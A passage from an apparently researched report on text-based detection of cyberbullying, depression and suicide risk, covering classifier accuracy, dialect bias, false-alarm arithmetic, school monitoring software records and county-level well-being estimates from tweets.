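The text classifier's high score for aggression is no better than the score from flagging everything. Both classifiers detect intent to harm to some degree, and combining them raised the F1 to 0.54, which is probably the most useful result in the study. The F1 of 0.78 for detecting a target more powerful than the author is less useful than it looks, because these cases are mostly people insulting celebrities, whose large followings are easy to measure. In bullying, the author usually has more power than the target, and the F1 for detecting this was 0.18.

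The annotators also disagreed a good deal. Their kappa was 0.42 for intent to harm, 0.18 for repetition and 0.10 for whether the author was more powerful, so some of the classifiers' errors on these criteria must come from unreliable labels. Ziems and colleagues say all the F1 scores should be above 0.8 before anyone uses such classifiers in practice.

### What emotion words contribute

Van Hee and colleagues provide an early benchmark for detecting cyberbullying in single posts. They collected 113,698 English and 78,387 Dutch posts from the question-and-answer site ASKfm. Trained linguists labelled every post that was part of a bullying episode, whether a bully, a victim or a bystander wrote it. These made up 4.7% of the English posts and 7% of the Dutch ones. The linguists' agreement on this label (kappa) was 0.59 in English and 0.69 in Dutch, much higher than the agreement among the online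 workers who labelled Twitter posts.

The researchers tested several kinds of information on English posts that they had kept out of training:

| Information used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of swear words and insults | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Sentiment and emotion dictionaries | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Words and short phrases | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| All but the swear-word list, plus letter sequences | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

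The swear-word list flagged 37% of ordinary posts, because teenagers swear at their friends. The dictionaries, including LIWC, did far better and came close to the classifier that used the words themselves. Emotion therefore carries information about bullying, but most of it is already in the words. A version that used topics instead of the dictionaries scored 0.63, almost as high as the best version. The best Dutch classifier scored 0.59.

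Posts by victims and their defenders were the hardest to detect. The best English classifier missed 44% of them, compared with 25% of curses and 21% of posts with sexual content. Defensive posts are often short and contain less aggressive language. When victims get angry, a classifier can mistake them for bullies, since both often express anger and disgust.

Some researchers use emotion to distinguish the roles of people involved in cyberbullying. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Role Identification based Method for Cyberbullying Analysis in Social Edge Computing*, gathered 1.47 million posts by 3,231 people involved in ten public scandals on Weibo, a Chinese social network. A program grouped these people by what they wrote, the sentiment of their posts and how they used the site, and the researchers interpreted the result as nine roles. The program formed the groups without labels showing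 who had bullied whom, so the roles are best read as descriptions of behaviour.

### Training on emotion before training on bullying

Few texts are labelled for bullying and many are labelled for emotion, so a model trained on emotion first might need fewer bullying examples. Studies of related kinds of abuse provide some precedent. *Joint Modelling of Emotion and Abusive Language Detection* (2020) found that training one model to detect emotion and abuse together improved abuse detection on Twitter, and *AngryBERT* (2021) reported a similar gain for hate speech.

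Yi, Zubiaga and Long (2024), in *Detecting harassment and defamation in cyberbullying with emotion-adaptive training*, applied the idea to the bullying of celebrities. Their 2,907 texts comprised 1,204 cases of harassment, 250 of defamation and 1,453 of neither. They also relabelled 3,700 comments from GoEmotions, the Reddit dataset, treating comments that expressed anger or disgust as harassment, surprise as defamation, and joy or gratitude as harmless. They trained nine language models, from BERT to Llama 3, on these comments and then on 291 real examples, and compared them with the same models trained on the 291 examples alone.

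With the emotion comments, the average F1 over the three categories rose from 0.57 to 0.78. Averaging the nine models' published scores for each kind of bullying shows where the gain came from:

| Training data | Harassment | Defamation |
|---|---|---|
| 291 bullying examples | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Emotion comments only | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Emotion comments, then 291 examples | 0.88 | 0.63 |

A model trained only on emotion comments recognised harassment about as well as one trained on the 291 examples. This is decent evidence that detecting abusive comments is largely a matter of detecting anger and disgust. However, the study used single comments, so it doesn't test whether emotion helps to recognise repeated abuse.

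The larger gain, on defamation, is harder to interpret. The defamatory texts were false celebrity news stories from a fake-news dataset, and by the paper's count they averaged 1,985 words, against 455 for the harassing ones. A model could probably identify many of them by length and journalistic style without detecting any falsehood. Without the emotion comments, five of the nine models identified no defamatory texts correctly. They had seen only 20 examples of defamation, and four passes through 291 texts in batches of 32 adjust a model's weights only about 40 times. The 3,700 extra comments allowed more than 460 further adjustments, so the improvement may come partly from longer training, regardless of the labels. Pretraining on the same number of comments labelled by subject would show whether the emotion labels mattered.

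The errors also cast doubt on the link between surprise and defamation. After training on emotions alone, the model that Yi and colleagues examined grouped about 70% of the defamatory stories with joy and gratitude. One of these stories was a cheerful item about a celebrity's puppy helping her recover from surgery. Emotion training also helped less as the number of bullying examples grew. A model trained on about 1,300 of them without emotion training did roughly as well as an emotion-trained model given 210. The method is therefore most useful when only a few hundred labelled examples are available.

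### Moving to another platform

A detector trained on one platform may fail on the next, as depression classifiers often do. Larochelle and Khoury (2020), in *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection*, trained the same kind of neural network on each of eight datasets and tested each version on all eight. The datasets covered insults, hate speech, personal attacks and other abuse. Only one, from the question-and-answer site Formspring, had labels for cyberbullying by name. These are results for its test messages, with F1 calculated from the published precision and recall:

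| Trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formspring | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Offensive and hateful tweets | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Insults on a social network | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Racist and sexist tweets | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| All eight datasets merged | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments found most of the bullying, but four of every five messages it flagged were harmless. Elsewhere, precision or recall fell by as much as 0.8 when a classifier was tested on another dataset. Transfer could be poor even between datasets on the same subject. A classifier trained on hateful and offensive tweets and one trained on hate speech from a white-supremacist forum each found less than a fifth of the abusive messages in the other's dataset.

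Differences in vocabulary are part of the explanation. Larochelle and Khoury found that the abusive messages in most pairs of datasets shared almost no characteristic words. Some neutral words also appeared only in abusive messages in one dataset and only in harmless messages in another, so a classifier could learn them as false clues. The datasets' creators had also defined abuse differently, so flagging the same message could be correct in one dataset and an error in another.

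Larochelle and Khoury recommend merging datasets, which gave the best F1 of the combination methods they tried. This advice is doubtful for detecting bullying. On Formspring, the merged classifier did worse than the one trained on Formspring alone, presumably because the other seven datasets trained it to detect something else. A school would probably do better with a modest number of labelled conversations from its own pupils, though collecting them raises problems of consent.

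### Results with large language models

A language model that needs no labelled examples avoids some of this trouble. *Chinese Cyberbullying Detection* (2025) reports that Qwen-7B, a small Chinese model, classified messages with 76% accuracy and an F1 of 0.78 without any examples, while BERT reached 63% accuracy after training on 600 messages. A few examples considerably improved the language models' results.

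If the F1 is for the bullying category, the two Qwen figures imply that between 42% and 66% of the test messages were bullying, compared with about 5% on ASKfm. A much larger share of the same model's flags would therefore be false on ordinary traffic, where nearly all messages are harmless.

Models of that size are weak by the standards of late 2026. Current ones would very likely do better on the same messages, and they are better able to recognise a joke. But *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, a survey from May 2026, still describes most research as the detection of isolated posts. Even a more capable model can't take the other three parties into account if its only input is Chloe's latest message. Whoever builds the system has to decide whether to supply the history, which would mean storing and analysing far more of what children write to each other.

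### Jokes, slurs and rumours

Researchers report that classifiers mistake some harmless messages for hostile ones and miss some harmful messages that sound harmless.

Banter is the most common case of the first kind. Ziems and colleagues showed their annotators a thread in which one user swears at a friend and calls her a bitch while they exchange jokes. In an Instagram study they cite, only 30% of the sessions with profanity were cyberbullying. The most negative posts in that study were about politics, sport and matters between friends, and weren't bullying either.

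Groups that are often targets of abuse also reuse their abusers' words among themselves, as drag queens do with homophobic slurs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2021 test in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity-scoring service. It rated many of the drag queens' accounts more toxic than white nationalists' accounts. An earlier study found that Google's toxicity classifier gave high scores even to sentences without slurs, such as "I am a gay man", because "gay" had appeared so often as an insult in its training data.

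Sarcasm and mock friendliness cause classifiers to miss bullying. For example, Van Hee and colleagues' classifier missed the bullying post "You might want to do some sports ahah x". The post has no negative words, and the "x" is a kiss. It is an insult only if the reader is self-conscious about his weight and the writer knows it. The classifier also missed misspelt insults, which suggests that a determined bully could avoid detection quite easily.

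Rumours are harder still to detect, since a sentence like "She slept with her ex" is neutral in form. In the ASKfm study, the best English classifier missed 38% of defamatory posts, but there were only 21 such posts, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The category is also hard for a model to learn because even trained linguists labelled it inconsistently. The annotators' kappa for defamation was 0.15 in English and zero in Dutch, so the Dutch pair agreed no more often than chance.

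Exclusion may leave no trace in the text. If Chloe had moved the party to a new chat without Priya, the old chat would have gone quiet, and software that reads messages would have had nothing to score.

### False alarms on African American English

These classifiers mislabel some people's ordinary writing as hostile more often than other people's. Most of the evidence concerns African American English, which has its own consistent grammar, including the use of "be" to mark a habit, as in "I be out every Friday".

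Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that in several widely used datasets, features of African American English went together with labels for toxicity. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They ran all five on tweets by people whose vocabulary closely matched that of mostly Black neighbourhoods or mostly white ones. These are the shares of tweets that received each label:

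| Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Hate speech (dataset with the "offensive" label) | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

Nobody had labelled these tweets by hand, so the table shows only how often the classifiers flagged each group's tweets, and some of the flags may have been correct. Davidson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing only tweets that contained the same swear word or slur. The gap was usually smaller but persisted, so differences in how often the groups use these words can't explain all of it.

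This bias affects bullying research. Ziems and colleagues selected aggressive tweets with a classifier from the 2017 study whose dataset produced the "offensive" row above, so their sample probably contains too many harmless tweets by Black users. They also used the classifier to count repeated aggression in threads.

Emotion classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) supplied the labels that the earlier comparison lacked. They selected 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them rich in features of African American English, and had only African American speakers of the dialect label the emotions in that half. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the General American English tweets that expressed none, and in 60% of such tweets in African American English. In African American English,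 the language model GPT-4o mini was 2.8 times as likely to detect anger in tweets without it, and four times as likely to miss joy, as in General American English.

The exact rates depend partly on the researchers' choices. They counted an emotion as present if a classifier scored it 0.05 or higher, a very low threshold that inflates false alarms for everyone. Three people labeled the African American English tweets, and about a quarter of those tweets had only one annotator. But the three agreed well on anger (kappa 0.71) and tended to see more of it than the other annotators did. More anger labels mean fewer false alarms, so the choice of annotators is unlikely to have created the gap.

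Swearing explains part of it, because the classifiers' scores and the judgments of annotators who didn't speak the dialect depended more on profanity than the speakers' judgments did. Outsiders, who supply most labels, apparently read many words that speakers use casually as angry. A 2022 study that *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

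Training a bullying detector on emotion data may bias it against African American English. Yi and colleagues used comments labelled for anger and disgust in GoEmotions as examples of harassment. One of the classifiers that Dorn and colleagues tested was also trained on GoEmotions, and it wrongly detected anger 2.3 times as often in African American English. A bullying detector trained on these labels could plausibly flag harmless messages from Black teenagers as harassment more often than equally harmless messages from white teenagers. Yi and colleagues didn't test for this.

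To reduce racial bias, Sap and colleagues suggested telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect or its writer's likely race before they judged it. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) tried to correct the bias during training, but no dataset had labels for both toxicity and dialect, so the researchers had to combine separate collections and assume that tweets associated with African American users were mostly harmless.

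These efforts don't seem to have fixed the tools people use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as Standard American English on average, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". Dorn and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o mini that its makers had trained further on oral histories, folk tales and community publications, partly to make it fairer. Its false-alarm rate for anger was still 2.6 times as high in African American English, compared with 2.8 times for the original model. Nobody has repeated the same test over the years, so it is hard to say whether the gap has narrowed, but it clearly hasn't closed.

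Correcting scores by dialect would require software that guesses each writer's dialect, and *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such guesses are unreliable and can amount to guessing race. Having speakers of a dialect label its texts avoids that problem during training. Most research on racial bias in abuse detection covers only African American English, so a school whose pupils write in several other dialects or mix two languages would have little published evidence on how often the software misreads them. It would also have to recruit annotators for each dialect or language mix.

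## Choosing a threshold and counting the false alarms

Whoever runs a classifier has to choose its threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The share of flags that are wrong also depends heavily on how common the condition is.

### From recall to precision

Take N people, a share b of whom have the condition. A classifier with recall r and false positive rate f correctly flags N × b × r people and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, so N cancels out:

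precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 adults, 8% of whom are depressed, and sets the threshold to catch 60% of the depressed patients. It will correctly flag 48 of the 80. The number of false alarms depends on the AUC. If the scores of depressed and well patients form two bell curves of equal spread, the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is

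distance = √2 × z(AUC)

where z(AUC) is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. For an AUC of 0.69, which Eichstaedt and colleagues got from Facebook posts, z is 0.50 and the peaks are 0.70 apart. A threshold that catches 60% of the depressed patients lies 0.25 below their peak, and therefore 0.45 above the peak of the well patients. About 33% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the clinic wrongly flags about 300 of its 920 well patients. With 48 correct flags, its precision is 14%.

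An AUC of 0.90 would put the peaks 1.81 standard deviations apart and cut the false positive rate to 6%. The clinic would then have 55 false flags and a precision of 47%, so a flagged patient would still be slightly more likely to be well than depressed. Most classifiers in the literature are much less accurate than this (Fisher and colleagues' pooled AUC was 0.79).

### Balanced test sets and rare events

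The next table shows results for the same two classifiers, at the same thresholds, for a test set in which half the people are depressed and for an event that happens to one person in 1,000.

| People screened | AUC | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, half of them cases | 0.69 | 300 | 164 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 1,000, half of them cases | 0.90 | 300 | 30 | 91% | 0.72 |
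| 1,000, 8% of them cases | 0.69 | 48 | 301 | 14% | 0.22 |
| 1,000, 8% of them cases | 0.90 | 48 | 55 | 47% | 0.53 |
| 100,000, 0.1% of them cases | 0.69 | 60 | 32,700 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| 100,000, 0.1% of them cases | 0.90 | 60 | 5,900 | 1% | 0.02 |

Recall is 60% in every row, and each classifier's false positive rate stays the same. Precision changes because there are more well people. Testing on equal numbers of cases and controls sets the base rate at 50%, and the resulting F1 depends on that choice. A paper could accurately report an F1 of 0.72 for a classifier that would score 0.53 in this clinic.

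Training a classifier on equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people also distorts its scores. If it gives a patient a 50% probability of depression, her posts are equally typical of both groups, so her real probability is the clinic's base rate, 8%. A score of 90% corresponds to a real probability of about 44%. A clinic can make this correction only if it knows its own base rate.

Research on predicting suicide has the same problem in a more extreme form. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies, most of which used health records rather than posts. In one of these studies (Edgcomb, 2023), 47% of the 600 children treated in emergency departments had harmed themselves, and 90% of the flags were correct. If one child in 100 had harmed themselves, about 10% of the flags would be correct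 at the same recall and false positive rate.

Across the pooled studies, the classifiers typically flagged 6.5 to 9.9 times as large a share of cases as of non-cases. Spittal and colleagues calculated the precision that a ratio of 10 would give in different populations. It would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population, where they put the rate at 0.01% a year, 17% for suicide among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in the same group. They conclude that the classifiers are too inaccurate for finding cases or deciding who gets treatment, and that hospitals should assess the needs of everyone they treat for self-harm.

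That conclusion may be too strict for treatment that is cheap and harmless. A group with a 17% risk of suicide, where the usual risk is 2%, deserves extra help if it is available. The stronger argument for helping everyone is that the classifiers also miss many people. Pooled recall ranged from 45% to 82%, depending on the outcome and the study design.

### What follows a flag

Raising the threshold does little for a weak classifier. These are the results for the clinic's 1,000 patients at an AUC of 0.69:

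| Recall | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 101 | 19% |
| 60% | 48 | 301 | 14% |
| 90% | 72 | 662 | 10% |

A clinic that gives up half of the 48 cases raises its precision from 14% to only 19%. Where to set the threshold therefore depends mostly on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed case does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, flagging someone whose probability of being a case is p is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is when

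p > F ÷ (F + M)

The harm of a false alarm depends on what happens after it. The ratios below are invented to show the calculation, and people will disagree about them.

| What follows a flag | Harm of a missed case, compared with a false alarm | Flag people above |
|---|---|---|
| A questionnaire | 20 times as great | 5% |
| A talk with a counsellor | 5 times as great | 17% |
| A message to parents | Equal | 50% |
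| A visit from the police | A quarter as great | 80% |

The last ratio compares sending the police with a milder response, such as having a counsellor call. It may look callous, since a missed case could end in a death, but the police may add little that a counsellor could not do. A classifier that suits one of these uses can be unfit for another. With an AUC of 0.69 and a base rate of 8%, very few people would have a probability above 50%, so a school that followed this table would almost never message parents.

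At the other end, the threshold for giving a questionnaire is below the clinic's base rate, so the clinic may not need a classifier. Suppose the questionnaire has a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 15%. Given to all 1,000 patients, it would identify 68 of the 80 depressed people and wrongly identify 138 others. Given only to the 349 people the classifier flagged, it would identify 41 and wrongly identify 45, if the two tests make unrelated errors. Using the classifier first would save 651 people a few minutes each but miss 27 more depressed people. That is a poor trade for patients already in the waiting room, but it might be a better one for people who would otherwise never see a questionnaire.

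A mild first step also makes false alarms easier to correct. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that responds to a worrying message by asking the pupil whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours. If the pupil confirms a severe problem, the chatbot gives a questionnaire on suicide risk and a hotline number, helps the pupil write a safety plan and notifies school staff. The 13-year-old in Tennessee who was arrested over a joke might have cleared it up by answering such a question.

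### Screening the same people repeatedly

A clinic screens a patient once, but monitoring software scores people again whenever they write. O'Daffer and Bloss found that 12 of 14 school monitoring companies report watching pupils around the clock. If a well pupil has a false alarm in any given week with probability f, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in n weeks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

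With a false alarm rate of 1% a week, about a third of well pupils would have at least one false alarm during a 40-week school year if the weeks were independent. They are not really independent, because a boy who writes horror stories one week is likely to write another the next. This lowers the number of pupils with false alarms, but the same few pupils get them repeatedly.

eRisk, a yearly research competition, tests programs under similar conditions. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, describe a test with 909 Reddit users, 102 of them in the depressed group. A server releases each user's discussion threads one at a time, oldest first, and after each thread the program either raises an alert, which is final, or waits for more. The main score, ERDE (early risk detection error), averages a cost over all users, so lower is better. A missed case costs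 1, a false alarm costs about 0.13, and a correct alert after k threads costs

1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − 50))

This formula in effect sets a deadline at about 50 threads. The penalty for delay is below 0.01 up to thread 45, is 0.5 at thread 50 and exceeds 0.99 from thread 55, so an alert after seven threads scores practically the same as one after 40. Depressed users in the 2025 test averaged 398 threads over 1,695 days, or about one every four days, so the deadline falls roughly seven months into the record. The record starts with the oldest thread, not the onset of the illness, so an alert that eRisk counts as early may come years before the person became depressed, or long after.

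The penalty for a false alarm is similarly arbitrary. According to *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019), the organisers of the 2017 competition set it to the share of depressed users in the test, 52 out of 401. By the threshold formula above, a program gets its best ERDE by flagging anyone whose probability exceeds about 11%, regardless of what happens to people after they are flagged. With that penalty, on the 2025 users, a program that flagged nobody would score 0.112 and one that flagged everybody at once would score 0.115, so a score is only meaningful if it is clearly below 0.11.

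In *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, Chiu (2026) tried to cut false alarms by flagging users only after their scores had stayed high for three threads in a row. On 179 users held back from training, one version flagged all 20 depressed users and 17 of the 159 others. In the official test of 523 users, the same version found 71% of the depressed users with a precision of 72%, so much of the earlier perfect recall was due to the small sample. Chiu's versions scored between 0.07 and 0.09 on ERDE in that test, and their best F1 was 0.73.

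Waiting for more threads hardly reduced the false alarms. In a version that had learned when to raise an alert, they fell from 17 to 16 between one thread and three. Nine of the users without depression had scores above 0.90 throughout, and Chiu describes the most persistent false alarms as people who write with empathy about depression. The classifier will keep flagging someone who regularly comforts depressed strangers, however long it waits, and any threshold high enough to exclude them would also miss many people with depression.

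### What schools have recorded

Vendors rarely publish false alarm rates, so most of the evidence comes from records that journalists obtained from schools. These figures are all for the monitoring company Gaggle and come from Education Week (2019), Lurye, and Bryan and Lurye (2025), *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*.

| District and period | Volume | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Evergreen, Washington, September 2018 to March 2019 | Over 9,000 incidents | 84% were minor, such as profanity |
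| Lawrence, Kansas, ten months | Over 1,200 alerts | Almost two-thirds were non-issues, over 200 of them homework |
| Owasso, Oklahoma, 2023–24 | Close to 1,000 alerts | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment |
| Vancouver, Washington, October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 pupils | About 10% of all pupils |
| Polk County, Florida, four years | Nearly 500 alerts | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

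The districts are hard to compare because they counted different things. Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, so it had about one alert a year for every 800 pupils, compared with one pupil in ten in Vancouver. The Polk figure covers alerts that reached the school safety programme, which were probably only the most serious ones. The Evergreen figure includes swearing in college admissions essays.

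If flags fell on pupils at random, flagging 0.2% of them each week would be enough to reach Vancouver's 10% in a year. At the district's arts school, about one pupil in four set off an alert, quite possibly because pupils there write more fiction. One of them had written a short story with a mildly violent scene, and the principal called her in.

Bryan and Lurye explain that Gaggle's software sends a screenshot of each suspicious item to the company's reviewers, who alert the school only if they think the problem may be serious. The Lawrence figure looks worse in this light, because the alerts had presumably passed that check and school officials still dismissed most of them. The reviewers see a screenshot and know nothing about the pupil, whereas a teacher may recognise the item as last week's assignment.

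Lightspeed Systems, a competitor, argues in *Lightspeed's response to AP's coverage of school safety tech* that an alert about a joke or a passing comment isn't the same as a false positive. That is defensible if the software's job is to find violent language, because the joke does contain it. But a school that wants to find pupils in danger needs to know how many of the flagged pupils were in danger, and for that purpose the joke is a false alarm. A vendor and a school can therefore report very different precision from the same alerts, so anyone who publishes a precision figure needs to state what the alerts were checked against.

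Even correct alerts can be too many for staff to handle. Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use* reports nearly 190 alerts within weeks of Gaggle's introduction, many outside school hours. The superintendent admitted that staff were unprepared. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts, which presumably also meant detecting fewer pupils in trouble.

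Lawrence has since replaced Gaggle with another product, ManagedMethods. Students asked for records about the change in October 2025. A judge ruled in April 2026 that the district had failed to respond properly, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*. Alert counts for the new software do not seem to be public.

Recall probably falls once pupils know about the monitoring. A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm risk, but that pupils find ways round it once they realise it is flagging them. One Oklahoma girl stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. But a pupil near Seattle who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages on a monitored account because staff would read them.

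### Facebook and ChatGPT

MPR News reported that Facebook's suicide-prevention system produced 3,500 reports in its first year, but that figure alone is not enough to calculate precision or recall. That would also require the number of posts the classifier flagged, what responders found when they arrived, and an estimate of how many people the system missed.

OpenAI has published estimates for ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users in a given week whose conversations show signs of three kinds of trouble:

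| Sign | Share of weekly users | Users per million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 |

Over a longer period the shares must be at least as large, but we can't tell from these figures how much larger. If the same people showed suicidal signs every week, the yearly share would still be 0.15%. If a random group showed them each week, it would be about 7.5%.

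OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers a lot. Suppose its system detects 80% of the users with suicidal signs and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. If it flagged 0.15% of all users, only about 0.06% would have shown such signs, and about two-thirds of the flags would be errors. The company compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It did not publish the precision or recall behind the estimates, so readers can't tell how far to correct them. The system also looks for these signs in the text of the conversation, so a novelist who asks for help with a suicidal character could produce some of them.

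These October 2025 estimates appear to be the company's latest of their kind. Later public evidence mostly concerns the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. In the test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, those alerts failed to reach the parents of newly linked accounts. A high threshold could explain that result, as could a rule that waits for more than one conversation. Either would reduce false alarms but miss a teenager's first plea for help.

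### Whether flagging people helps them

No trial seems to show that people do better because software flagged their writing. Bryan and Lurye report that no independent research shows that school monitoring measurably lowers suicide rates or violence, and they cite a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. O'Daffer and Bloss also note that there is little research on whether the products work. RAND researchers write in TIME that nobody has studied how many at-risk pupils the programs miss. There is also no record of what schools and police do after an alert, or of what happens to the pupil.

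Clinical research is not much further along. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Mental Health*, reviewed 92 studies and concluded that few had evaluated large language models in real healthcare settings.

Some related studies don't establish whether flagging a pupil prevents a crisis. *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk* examined how high schools adopted a dashboard that rates pupils' suicide risk from their social media. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* used data from Bark, whose school software covered more than five million children, to look for online activity that precedes suicidal behaviour. Knowing what comes before a crisis might improve the flags, but it doesn't show that they work. The Alongside study followed pupils before and after they used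 the chatbot, so it can't separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary recovery, or the effect of its flags from that of its other features.

Supporters of monitoring rely on individual cases. Lawrence officials told Lurye that the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and counsellors in Vancouver value the chance to meet pupils they did not know. Some of these pupils very likely got help sooner. Without a comparison group, no one knows how many would have told a friend or a teacher anyway.

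The harms are just as poorly counted, but some individual cases are known. The Vancouver documents include at least six pupils who were potentially outed to school officials after writing about their sexuality or gender. The school board in Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that an alert had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. A lawyer told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary psychiatric examination as traumatic, so even some of Polk County's 72 hospitalisations may have done more harm than good.

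Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, roughly enough to hire one more counsellor instead. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, points out that extra alerts won't improve suicide prevention where there are too few counsellors to answer them. At Gulf Coast State College in Florida, alerts from Social Sentinel revealed nothing dangerous in two years, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Colleges spend thousands on AI to prevent suicides and shootings*. One alert was about a spear-fishing gun offered as a tournament prize.

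A trial with suicide as its outcome would be impractically large. At the yearly rate of 0.01% that Spittal and colleagues use, it would need about 3.5 million pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction. The total, about seven million, is more than the six million pupils Gaggle monitors. Self-harm is far more common, at about 1.5% a year, so a trial with self-harm as its outcome would need about 23,000 pupils in each group. Researchers would have to assign whole schools at random, which raises the number, but a few districts the size of Vancouver could run the self-harm trial by switching the software on in half of their schools.

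## Estimating the well-being of a county from its posts

Errors in a county's score are harder to notice than errors in a person's, because no parent or patient can tell that the county's number is wrong. Surveys offer little to check it against. Mangalik and colleagues note that the national surveys that track depression don't regularly measure anxiety. Surveys are also usually too small to show how one county coped in one week of 2020.

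### From tweets to a weekly score

Mangalik and colleagues began with 2.7 billion posts by 2.6 million Twitter users in 2019 and 2020. Their procedure had six main steps:

1. Find each user's county from the coordinates attached to a post or the place named in the profile. Profiles gave the right place 93% of the time in an earlier check against human judgment. The researchers did not guess locations from wording, since the same words would then decide both where a user lived and how depressed she seemed.
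2. Remove reposts, posts with links, duplicates and posts not in English. This left about a billion posts by 2.2 million people, and probably removed much of what bots publish.
3. Leave out anyone who posted fewer than three times in a given week. This cut the weekly records by 37%.
4. Score each remaining person for depression and for anxiety, from 0 to 5.
5. Weight people so that a county's Twitter users match its population in the census.
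6. Average the weighted scores for each county and week, provided that enough people posted.

The score in step 4 is a weighted word count:

score = Σ (word's share of everything the person wrote that week × weight of the word)

The word weights came from a model trained on earlier social media posts, mainly from Facebook. Because people write differently on Twitter, the researchers removed first names and words that were much more or less common there than in the earlier posts. This cut the list from 7,680 words to 5,469, and they then re-estimated the weights. Scoring each person before averaging keeps an account that posts 500 times a week from counting more than one that posts three times.

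A county got its own score only in weeks when at least 200 people posted there, or 50 in a looser version. Of about 3,100 counties, 366 ever met the stricter requirement and 725 the looser one. The researchers merged the others, which were mostly rural, into one "super-county" per state, so two farming counties at opposite ends of a state can share a score.

### Reweighting to the census

Poststratification, the weighting in step 5, corrects for the fact that Twitter's users are not a cross-section of the population. Each person's weight is

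weight = group's share of the county's population ÷ group's share of the county's Twitter sample

If people over 65 make up 20% of a county but 2% of its Twitter sample, each of them must be counted ten times for the sample to match the county's age distribution. In a sample of 100 users, two people then represent a fifth of the county, and one of them having a bad week can noticeably change the county's score.

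Twitter doesn't record its users' ages or incomes, so researchers estimate these from language too. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, did this for 6 million users in 2,041 counties. Their estimates of age and gender were good, but estimated income correlated with real income at only 0.41. They then tested whether weighting helped tweets predict four county figures: life satisfaction, self-rated poor health, and deaths from heart disease and from suicide. These are the average correlations between predicted and actual figures:

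| Weighting by | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.640 |
| Age | 0.487 |
| Gender | 0.641 |
| Income | 0.599 |
| Education | 0.648 |
| All four, adjusted in turn until each matches | 0.541 |

The standard correction mostly made the predictions worse, partly because models that estimate age tend to give values close to the average age of the people they were trained on. In a typical county, the median estimated age of users was 22, compared with 39 in the census and about 29 for Twitter users in national surveys. Because few users are estimated to be old, those few get very large weights.

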